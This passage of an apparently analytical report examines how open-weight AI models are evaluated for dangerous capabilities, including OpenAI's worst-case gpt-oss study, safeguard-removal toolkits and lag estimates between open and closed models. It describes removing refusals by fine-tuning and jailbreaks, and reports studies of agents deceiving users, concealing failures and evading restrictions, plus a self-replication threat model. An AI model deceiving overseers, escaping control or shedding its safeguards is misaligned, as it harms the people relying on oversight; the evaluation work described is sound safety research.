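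| Struppek and colleagues: V4 Pro | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards | None |
| Sehwag: more than 30 models | None | None | Capability, safeguards | None |
| Wei and colleagues: biological models | None | Capability | None | None |
| Gray Swan: up to 54 models per test | Not a separate risk area | Safeguards | Safeguards | Behaviour (cheating) |
| METR: DeepSeek and Qwen models, 2025 | None | None | None | Capability (autonomous tasks) |

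For GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the two government institutes published dangerous-capability results on one of the four risks. CAISI also tested biology safeguards on one of the two models, but that test measured willingness to answer rather than ability. OpenAI tested what gpt-oss could do in biology with its refusals removed, which developers of open-weight models rarely do. Outside researchers have also evaluated Kimi K2.5 more broadly than the institutes usually do.

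### Tests for loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they can't readily stop it. Evaluators look for warning signs such as a model copying itself to other computers and continuing to run there (autonomous replication), misleading its users about what it is doing (deception), or secretly doing a task badly (sabotage). None of the UK AISI and CAISI assessments of GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and Kimi K3 listed in the table tests for any of these.

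METR's reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models are relevant to loss of control because a model has to manage long tasks alone before it can replicate or evade people for long. But the latest report is from June 2025, and open-weight models have improved greatly since. UK AISI's simulated networks give some newer evidence about long tasks. When a model stalls partway through an attack, however, UK AISI can't tell from the model's progress alone whether it lacks hacking skill or can't sustain a long plan. A model that lacks only hacking skill might still do well at other long tasks.

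There is more evidence on how models behave. According to AsiaOne, Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. Reuters found no evidence that these agents had independently escaped their operators' control. The count doesn't show how common the behaviour is, because it leaves out studies that looked for it and found nothing. It also covers only Chinese models, so it can't be used to compare them with American open-weight models.

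Irregular's instruction tests are more specific, but they involve a fairly mild violation. GLM-5.3 reproduced code it had been told not to reproduce. This is a good reason to check how the model handles restrictions before giving it access to important systems, as Irregular recommends, but it is weak evidence that the model would sabotage its users' work or resist being shut down.

A model's behaviour is also easier to change than its abilities. A company that fine-tunes GLM-5.3 for customer service might unintentionally make it more or less obedient, but the modified copy would still be able to write an exploit. Results about deception therefore apply less reliably to modified copies than results about hacking do. An evaluator could account for this by testing a few popular modified versions as well as the original.

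Autonomous replication needs a different test for open-weight models because they could download their own weights from a public website, while a closed model would first have to steal its weights from the developer's servers. An open-weight model would still need hardware to run on, which at the rental prices assumed earlier would cost about $72 an hour for Kimi K3 but far less for a small model. A useful test would check whether the model can get money or computing power without permission, install a working copy of itself and keep that copy running after someone tries to shut it down.

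## How hard evaluators push the model

After choosing a model, an evaluator must decide which version to test and how much effort to put into getting good results. This effort, called elicitation, covers the prompts, the tools, the token budget and any further training.

The version tested matters even for closed models. In spring 2026, UK AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview than the one it had first received, though the model's name had not changed. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version solved The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, in six of ten attempts and became the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower. An open-weight model can have any number of versions, because anyone with the weights can make one.

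### Three versions of the same model

In practice, evaluators of open-weight models choose between three kinds of version, and each answers a different question.

| Version | Question it answers | Whose use it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| As released | What does someone get by downloading the model and asking? | Ordinary users and casual misusers |
| With refusals reduced | What can the model already do once it stops refusing? | Someone who makes a modified copy, or downloads one |
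| With further training in a dangerous field | How capable could a determined group make it? | A well-funded team with data, engineers and computers |

Testing the released version shows a company what its staff or customers will experience. The results also apply to many potential misusers since, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many people won't have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. But the results are a poor guide to what a highly motivated attacker could do.

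The third version matters most for open-weight models because nobody can control who retrains them. This is one reason Tse and colleagues want a lower danger threshold for these models. A group that fails to improve the weights today can try again later with better data. But the third version is also the most expensive to test, and few evaluators have tried.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

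Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI made the most detailed public attempt to push a model hard, and Wallace and colleagues published the results on 5 August 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all the models in the study, so the study is now more useful as an example of how to run such a test than as evidence about current danger.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and perhaps a few million dollars for computing. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but not build a comparable model from scratch. They worked on the larger of the two gpt-oss models and tested it in biology and hacking. They left out the third risk that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve AI systems, because they thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and modest further training was unlikely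 to change this.

The evaluators first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell close to zero, and it kept its abilities on general benchmarks. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to make one copy better at biology with the help of web searches and another better at hacking exercises.

The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, and they also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how gpt-oss did after the extra training.

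| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about making biological threats) | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench (problems with unpublished protocols) | Worse | Clearly better |
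| Average of four tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing; the other two not tested |

The trained model did well on written questions, beating the approximate expert score of 20% on Gryphon Free Response. It still fell short of experts at debugging protocols, although the researchers had added training to address this weakness.

Training made much less difference in hacking. The score on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75%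 of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws, but would probably attract attention doing so in a live network.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Their hacking result, a score of zero on simulated networks, no longer describes what the leading open-weight models can do. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a different simulated network, without any extra training by the evaluators. Because the networks differ, the two results don't measure progress precisely.

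### The rivals did not get the same training

OpenAI tested R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking without retraining them. The researchers used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get around refusals on Gryphon Free Response, but they didn't train these models on biology or give them the same tools as OpenAI's own model. They acknowledge that this underestimates the models' worst-case abilities.

Suppose gpt-oss scores 60 after training and a rival scores 56 as released. The published results put gpt-oss four points ahead. If the same training would have raised the rival to 62, releasing gpt-oss gives a well-funded attacker nothing new on that test, because the attacker could have done better by retraining the rival. The comparison therefore makes gpt-oss look more dangerous, relative to existing models, than it is.

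For OpenAI's release decision, this bias errs on the side of caution. It strengthens the finding that gpt-oss added little marginal risk, because a fair comparison would probably have shown that it added even less. But the scores for the three rivals are too low, so the study understates how dangerous open-weight models were in August 2025. It also can't show that gpt-oss was the most dangerous of the four in the hands of a skilled attacker.

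Wallace and colleagues made two partial checks. They included Perplexity Deep Research, a product apparently built on R1 with web browsing, to see how much browsing might add to a rival. They also compared the rivals with the original gpt-oss without browsing. On most of the biology tests, at least one rival scored about as well as gpt-oss or better.

The study could also have underestimated gpt-oss itself. The researchers used simple tools and fairly small sets of training examples, and they didn't try putting back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. If a better-equipped attacker could have got much more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did, but not out of its rivals, the marginal risk would be larger than reported. There is no obvious reason to expect that, but gpt-oss was the only one of the four models that anyone had tested this way.

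### METR's review of the study

OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review its methods before the release. METR saw an early draft, a description of the training data, and results from a trial run on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. It did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The review also didn't cover actors with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and shares the result.

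METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17. METR counts eight, probably because it considers one urgent recommendation only partly addressed.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Getting more capability out of the model | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

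Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. A model that beat the experts there too might therefore have counted as High. METR asked for further checks on the test, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version after finding that an earlier one had overestimated their performance. OpenAI also added training on flawed protocols at METR's suggestion. The correction lowered the scores and the training was meant to raise them, which is a good sign that METR wasn't just looking for a particular answer.

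The unresolved item was METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert scores it would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. The argument for releasing gpt-oss depends on these criteria because the study mostly shows that gpt-oss is weaker than o3, and OpenAI judged o3 to be below High. Outsiders can check the comparison with o3 against the published scores, but they can't check OpenAI's judgment about o3.

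METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its account. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study from a passage about the threshold criteria. The review is therefore good evidence that OpenAI took elicitation seriously, but weaker evidence that gpt-oss was safe to release, which METR never claimed.

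### Before and after removing safeguards

OpenAI's study required specialist training data and a lot of computing. Reducing a model's refusals takes far fewer resources, so evaluators can do it for many models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides software for measuring models before and after this step. The paper tests it on Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, two now-old families, using models from half a billion to 405 billion parameters.

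The toolkit combines two measurements. One is accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions that draw on knowledge relevant to weapons. The other is compliance, the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The researchers multiply them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while modified ones complied with up to 95%. Taking compliance as 5% and 95%, accuracy multiplied by compliance rises from about 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest model and from about 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest.

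Before modification, the largest and smallest models look almost equally safe because both refuse nearly everything. An evaluator who tested only the released versions would miss that the largest has far more knowledge than the smallest. The safety gap, the difference between a model's results before and after modification, grew with size in both families.

The formula makes small models look more knowledgeable than they are. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25% right by guessing. If it complied with 95% of requests, it would score 0.24 (0.25 × 0.95). After a simple correction for guessing, the largest Llama model knows about 80% of the answers and the smallest about 40%. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that the score is only a proxy, because a model may be good at harmless questions and much worse at dangerous ones. The toolkit would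 then overestimate the danger.

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra describes a study in which her team tested several open-weight models on biology and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Removing the models' safeguards was trivial and cheap. Guerra adds that getting information out of a model is one small step towards an attack, which would also require materials, laboratory work and a means of release. The study supports the claim that refusals offer little protection, but it doesn't measure how much more likely an attack becomes.

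The other study, AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), examines a protection that is harder to remove, which is leaving hazardous data out of a protein model's initial training. Filtering weakened the targeted abilities and did little damage to others, but its effect didn't necessarily survive fine-tuning, as Wei and colleagues had also found for biological models. An evaluator therefore has to fine-tune such a model to find out how long the protection lasts.

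No published 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, V4 Pro, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 is known to have included training the model in a dangerous field, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The best public example of this most demanding kind of test therefore involves a model that is more than a year old.

### When a refusal looks like a failure

On Gryphon Free Response, the released version of gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, but the same model beat the experts after the extra training. The first score alone could have suggested that gpt-oss had no knowledge of the subject. Refusals by closed models can mislead in the same way. Their guardrails blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in, but this did not show whether the models could have done the work.

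The simplest remedy is to count refusals separately. Suppose a model faces 100 hacking tasks, solves 42, fails 28 and refuses 30. Its raw score is 42%, but it solved 60% of the 70 tasks it attempted. Had it attempted all 100, its score could have been anywhere from 42%, if it failed every task it had refused, to 72%, if it solved them all. The 60% figure is right only if the refused tasks were about as hard as the others, which is doubtful, since models may be more likely to refuse the tasks that look most like real attacks.

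Retrying refused tasks can narrow this range. UK AISI got past V4 Pro's occasional refusals this way. If a model refuses a task half the time, the chance that it refuses all five of five attempts is only about 3%. Retrying doesn't help with a model that always refuses the same request.

An evaluator can also ask harmless questions that need the same knowledge. The Safety Gap Toolkit does this and checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability, so it can record an answer even if the model would have refused to give one. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which anyone with the weights has. It works only for multiple-choice questions and can't show whether a model would complete a long attack.

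For long tasks, the best approach is to compare versions of the same model. METR asked OpenAI to report which failures were refusals and which reflected a lack of ability. OpenAI responded by publishing results for a version of gpt-oss whose only extra training was to stop refusing. The difference in results between this version and the released one is mostly due to refusals, while any further gain from specialist training comes from added ability or better tool use. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. In hacking, gpt-oss had never refused the test tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its results.

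Modifying a model can also damage it. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning away the safeguards typically lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although accuracy on the multiple-choice test barely changed. Another removal method caused no such loss. An evaluator who used the first method on a small model might mistake errors caused by the fine-tuning for limits of the original model. Giving the original and modified models the same harmless written questions would reveal the problem.

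### Token budgets

Even a model that never refuses can fail because it runs out of tokens, and a long attack may need millions of them. The safety research firm Lyptus Research worked with ten security professionals and used 291 hacking tasks to measure how a higher token limit affects a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million.

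Changing one setting, the budget, more than tripled the time horizon. Lyptus estimates that the time horizons of leading models have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and at that rate the same increase would take about ten months (log₂(10.5/3.1) ≈ 1.76 doublings).

The larger token budget may not explain all of the improvement. An unsigned summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, reports that Lyptus reran only the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If so, the model got a second attempt at those tasks as well as more tokens. Even on the original budget, a model with a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt would solve it within two attempts 75% of the time. A fairer comparison would give every task the same number of attempts at both budgets.

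UK AISI's results also suggest that small token budgets hide a lot of ability. AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens for its short cyber tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones, but it says this limit understates what models can do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. On its simulated networks, it allows 100 million tokens and thinks more would probably improve results further. Recent models benefit the most from larger budgets, so a fixed budget can make progress look slower than it is.

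UK AISI says that its July tests of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro "likely slightly" underestimated open-weight models because it didn't use elicitation designed for these particular models, such as better prompts or tools. The token limit applied to the closed models too, and when UK AISI repeated its comparison with 50 million tokens per task and a larger set of tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. This is consistent with Lyptus's result, since a larger token budget can greatly increase what an open-weight model can do without changing its position relative to closed ones.

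More tokens don't always help, either. GLM-5.2 used slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model to reach step 7 of The Last Ones, but it stalled around step 11, with most of the attack left to complete. Wallace and colleagues found that taking gpt-oss's most common answer from many attempts at each biology question did not improve its scores.

Whether "slightly" is right depends on how much effort the attacker makes. OpenAI's hacking training barely improved gpt-oss, which supports UK AISI's view. But when Z.ai trained the same base model further for GLM-5.3, its ExploitBench score more than doubled. UK AISI's estimate seems reasonable for an attacker who only improves the prompts and tools, but it could be much too low for a team that can retrain the model.

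Attackers also have no reason to stay within an evaluator's token limit. At the prices UK AISI used, raising the budget from two million to ten million tokens would increase the cost of an attempt with GLM-5.2 from about $0.92 to $4.60. With V4 Pro, ten million tokens would cost about $0.12.

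## How selection changes the reported gap between open and closed models

Expressing a model's score as a lag in months requires choosing the tasks, the closed models to compare it with, and a rule for what counts as a match. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, trailed the closed frontier by two to eight months, depending on these choices.

| Tests | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
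|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| UK AISI's short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI's simulated corporate network | None (V4 Pro fell below Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's technical report. The figure for the simulated network is a lower bound because V4 Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and, as UK AISI notes, was already behind the best closed models at hacking.

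### Why CAISI and DeepSeek disagree

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 are roughly level. CAISI tested both models on the same nine benchmarks, so its results show where its disagreement with DeepSeek comes from. The last column shows each benchmark's weight in CAISI's overall score if the five fields have equal weight and each field's weight is split equally among its benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Difference in points | Weight |
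|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 63% | 46% | −17 | 20% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 60% | 44% | −16 | 10% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% (estimate) | −14 | 20% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 79% | 74% | −5 | 10% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91% | 90% | −1 | 10% |
| FrontierScience (harder science problems) | 72% | 74% | +2 | 10% |
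| Three mathematics contests | 92–95% | 96–97% | +1 to +5 | 20% in total |

On the last four rows alone, V4 Pro looks about as good as Opus 4.6, as it does in DeepSeek's results. The longer lag comes mostly from the first three rows, none of which appears in DeepSeek's report. Those three make up a third of the benchmarks but half the weight, because hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each.

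### From scores to months

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI uses the formula introduced earlier, in which a model of ability θ completes a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ). Written out,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The odds of success, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, are then e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference in ability.

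CAISI reports ability in points, and every 200 additional points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. The Decoder describes nearly the same scale, a tenfold increase for every 400 points, but applies it to the probability of solving a task. The increase has to be in the odds, because a model that already succeeds half the time can't become ten times as likely to succeed.

GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and V4 Pro has 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by

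10^(460/400) ≈ 14.

If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1, so V4 Pro's odds are about 1/14 and its probability of success is about 7%. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 39% of the time. On one that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 88% of the time, which is why easy benchmarks make the two models look so similar.

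CAISI bases its eight-month estimate on two comparisons. V4 Pro performs similarly to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. On CAISI's trend lines, the leading American models tend to reach a given level roughly eight months before the leading Chinese ones. The lines use 16 benchmarks and 35 models, so they don't depend on V4 Pro alone.

Sampling error is too small to explain CAISI's disagreement with DeepSeek. If GPT-5 scores about 800 points, the top American score rose by 460 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. CAISI's 95% margin of error for V4 Pro is 28 points, or about half a month of progress, whereas using different benchmarks changes the estimated gap by six months.

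### Objections to CAISI's suite and its cost comparison

The weighting is open to question, since abstract puzzles count as much as all of mathematics and twice as much as PortBench. A company that wants a model for scientific questions would find DeepSeek's two-month figure closer to its own experience. CAISI is also an American agency that built two of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did worst, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench's tasks.

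CAISI's main defence is that it committed to the suite in advance and didn't choose benchmarks based on results. It also controlled token budgets and scaffolds so that the models had comparable conditions, and PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 use private, held-out tasks that the models shouldn't have trained on. Committing in advance rules out dropping benchmarks with unwelcome results, but it doesn't prove that the suite is well balanced.

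Epoch AI provides some independent support for using private tests. It notes evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Eight months is therefore probably a better estimate of V4 Pro's general lag than two months, but it is weak evidence about the lag in hacking, which makes up only a fifth of the score.

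CAISI also reports that V4 Pro is more cost efficient than other models of similar capability, but its comparison includes only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini (749 points), because CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

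The cost filter makes sense for a buyer choosing among cheap models, but it removes the expensive American models that would make V4 Pro look like a much better bargain. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, its closest match on short cyber tasks, and counted only tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28, a saving of about 98%. The two comparisons also used different tasks, but the choice of comparator probably explains much of the difference in their results.

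The cost comparison also leaves out both held-out benchmarks. CAISI's method couldn't yet handle PortBench's scoring, and the ARC-AGI-2 run with GPT-5.4 mini had technical problems. None of this affects the eight-month lag, which doesn't depend on GPT-5.4 mini or on prices.

### UK AISI's comparison of July 2026

UK AISI used 70 short tasks from its set of 96 so that it could compare new results with old ones. Of these, 18 were for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 were at apprentice level, 19 were for practitioners, and 8 were for experts. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

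GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the closed models that were best at hacking four months earlier. This was true at all four levels of difficulty, although the expert level had only eight tasks. V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

The gap was larger on the simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. UK AISI found broadly similar results on its other networks, but it treats them as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

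UK AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its internal tests in 2025. The new range covers GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test and V4 Pro on the short tasks, but not V4 Pro's result on the network. Including that result would have made the upper end more than seven months.

The narrowing on short tasks is more convincing, because the new gaps of four and five months are both below the old range of six to ten. But the 2025 models are unnamed, so the ten-month gap may have come from a weak model and the six-month gap from the leading one. In that case, GLM-5.2's four-month gap should be compared with the six-month gap, and the improvement would be only two months.

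UK AISI also warns that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large gains in April 2026. None of UK AISI's figures comes from matching an open-weight model to either one.

### Epoch AI's general index

In May 2026, Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to estimate that open-weight models lagged the best models by four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of the time was not significantly better. It then averaged the number of days between the two dates.

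Epoch AI uses a generous rule to decide when an open-weight model has caught up with an older model. It repeatedly resamples the benchmark scores at random, recalculates the index each time, and counts a match if the open model beats the older one in at least 5% of the samples. This rule gives a lag of four months. Epoch AI reports that the same data would give a lag of six months if the open model's best estimate had to be strictly higher than the older model's.

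Epoch also measures the gap from a later date than CAISI and UK AISI do. In its data, GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 has caught up with GPT-5 but not with Gemini 3 Pro.

Kimi K2.6 lags GPT-5 by more than eight months when counting from GPT-5's release, as CAISI did for V4 Pro. Epoch counts from the last day on which GPT-5 was the best model. If GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.6 were the only models, that would be the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out, and the lag would be five months. Much of the difference between CAISI's eight months and Epoch's four to six could therefore come from their different starting dates.

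Averaging the lag over every day has the opposite effect. Suppose a new open-weight model comes out every two months and is three months behind closed models on its release day. If the level it matches doesn't change, it will be five months behind when its successor arrives, so the average lag is four months. UK AISI and CAISI compare release dates, so their figures for a single model don't include the wait for the next one.

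Epoch AI's estimates also don't show the narrowing that UK AISI found. In October 2025, Epoch put the average lag at three months and about seven points, and by May 2026 at four months and eight points. The earlier estimate covers nearly three years and the later one only five months, so they don't prove that the gap was widening, but they suggest that UK AISI's result may be specific to hacking or to the models it chose.

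### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch's cyber index is closer to what UK AISI measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports as its main result, dated 16 October 2026, that GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open-weight model, matched the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the same range in its title.

The general index contains almost no hacking tests, so Epoch recalculated it with 34 additional cyber benchmarks. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

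σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C is the model's capability and D the benchmark's difficulty. The formula resembles CAISI's, except for the slope α, which allows some benchmarks to separate strong and weak models more sharply than others. Epoch then estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the reported gap. Epoch AI built its first cyber index to examine Mythos Preview, using about fifteen benchmarks that it says mostly measured how well a model constructs exploits. A model that was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them would have scored badly on this index.

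Epoch warns against using the specialised indices to compare long-term progress between fields, because its scaling makes them all rise at the same overall pace as the general index. This problem should affect the lag in months less than the gap in points, because stretching the scale changes the distance between two models' scores but not which older closed model has the same score as GLM-5.3.

CAISI estimated a shorter lag for GLM-5.3, putting it around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April, four months before GLM-5.3. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out around early February, six to seven months before it.

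So the two estimates differ on whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with the large gains of April. Fasano and colleagues compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on building complete exploits without help, and their comparison fits CAISI's figure better. But building exploits is one skill, and Epoch's index combines many more tests.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 two weeks after announcing the model, which adds a smaller uncertainty. The lag is half a month longer if one uses the publication date instead of the announcement date.

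### The Vals tests

Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, compared open and closed models on two simulated company networks. WIRED reported the results in November 2026, and Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* relays them. In one test, the models had to enter a corporate network through a public website, and in the other, they had to break into one company's network to reach another's.

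OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which is available only through a restricted programme, met an average of about 81% of the objectives across the two tests, and a DeepSeek model met 73%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attempt cost $2 to $3 in tokens with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

The averages conceal a much larger gap in the harder scenario, where OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek 21 (68%). If the averages give both scenarios equal weight and include these scores, the other scenario can be worked out:

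OpenAI: 2 × 81 − 87 = 75%
DeepSeek: 2 × 73 − 68 = 78%

DeepSeek would then have been slightly ahead on the easier network and 19 points behind on the harder one. This fits Mediafax's report that DeepSeek was sometimes level with the American model or slightly better. Which result matters more depends on the networks that attackers face, and two simulations are not enough to determine that.

The eight-point difference also can't be converted into months without testing older closed models on the same networks to find out when one of them first reached 73%. DeepSeek's lag would be roughly the time OpenAI's models took to go from 73% to 81%, whether that was six weeks or a year.

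### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Tasks | Closed models in the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Best hackers at each date | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Best hackers at each date | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | Publicly released American models | About 8 months |
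| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | General benchmarks | Models with enough public scores | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber benchmarks | Closed frontier on the cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Mediafax on Vals, November 2026 | A DeepSeek model | Two simulated networks | One restricted OpenAI model | 73% against 81% |

In the last column, the four-month lag in May is for general ability and the six- or seven-month lag in October is for hacking, and the models are different, so the figures do not show that the lag grew. CAISI's eight months and UK AISI's four are not comparable either. Both agencies tested V4 Pro, but the four-month figure is for GLM-5.2.

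A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. If open models are always four months behind and the closed frontier gains two points a month, open models trail by eight points. If progress speeds up to five points a month, they trail by 20. UK AISI could therefore find that the gap in months is narrowing while defenders with the best closed models are further ahead in skill than before.

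The lag also does not show whether an open-weight model is dangerous. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that, in a controlled test, the model still built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

### Taking the best of several noisy scores

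Someone who tests several open-weight models and reports the best one will usually overestimate its capabilities, because the top score tends to come from a capable model whose score was also raised by chance.

Suppose five open-weight models all have a true score of 50, and chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of four points. If the errors follow the usual bell curve and are independent, the highest of five scores will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the true value:

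50 + 1.16 × 4 ≈ 54.7.

If the closed frontier gains two points a month, the best open model appears more than two months closer to the frontier than it really is. With ten models instead of five, the average error rises to about six points, or three months.

The closed frontier is also the best of several noisy scores, so it tends to be too high as well, and the two errors partly cancel out when evaluators test similar numbers of open and closed models. If an institute compares one open-weight model with the best of ten closed ones, the lag looks too long rather than too short.

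A Security's test in November 2026 shows how little may separate first place from second. Each of its simulated applications contained 14 flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, or about 13 flaws versus 12. Across three runs, GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once. An evaluator could rank either model first, depending on whether it reports the average run or everything found in three.

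The simplest remedy is to retest the top-scoring model and publish the second score. That score is about right on average, because the luck that helped the model come first is unlikely to recur. Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts on The Last Ones would be easier to interpret if the institutes had repeated the test.

Choosing which benchmarks to publish has a similar effect. A developer that runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the ten where its model looks strongest will make the lag look shorter, even if every published score is accurate. CAISI's advance commitment protects well against this.

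### Leaving out restricted and unreleased models

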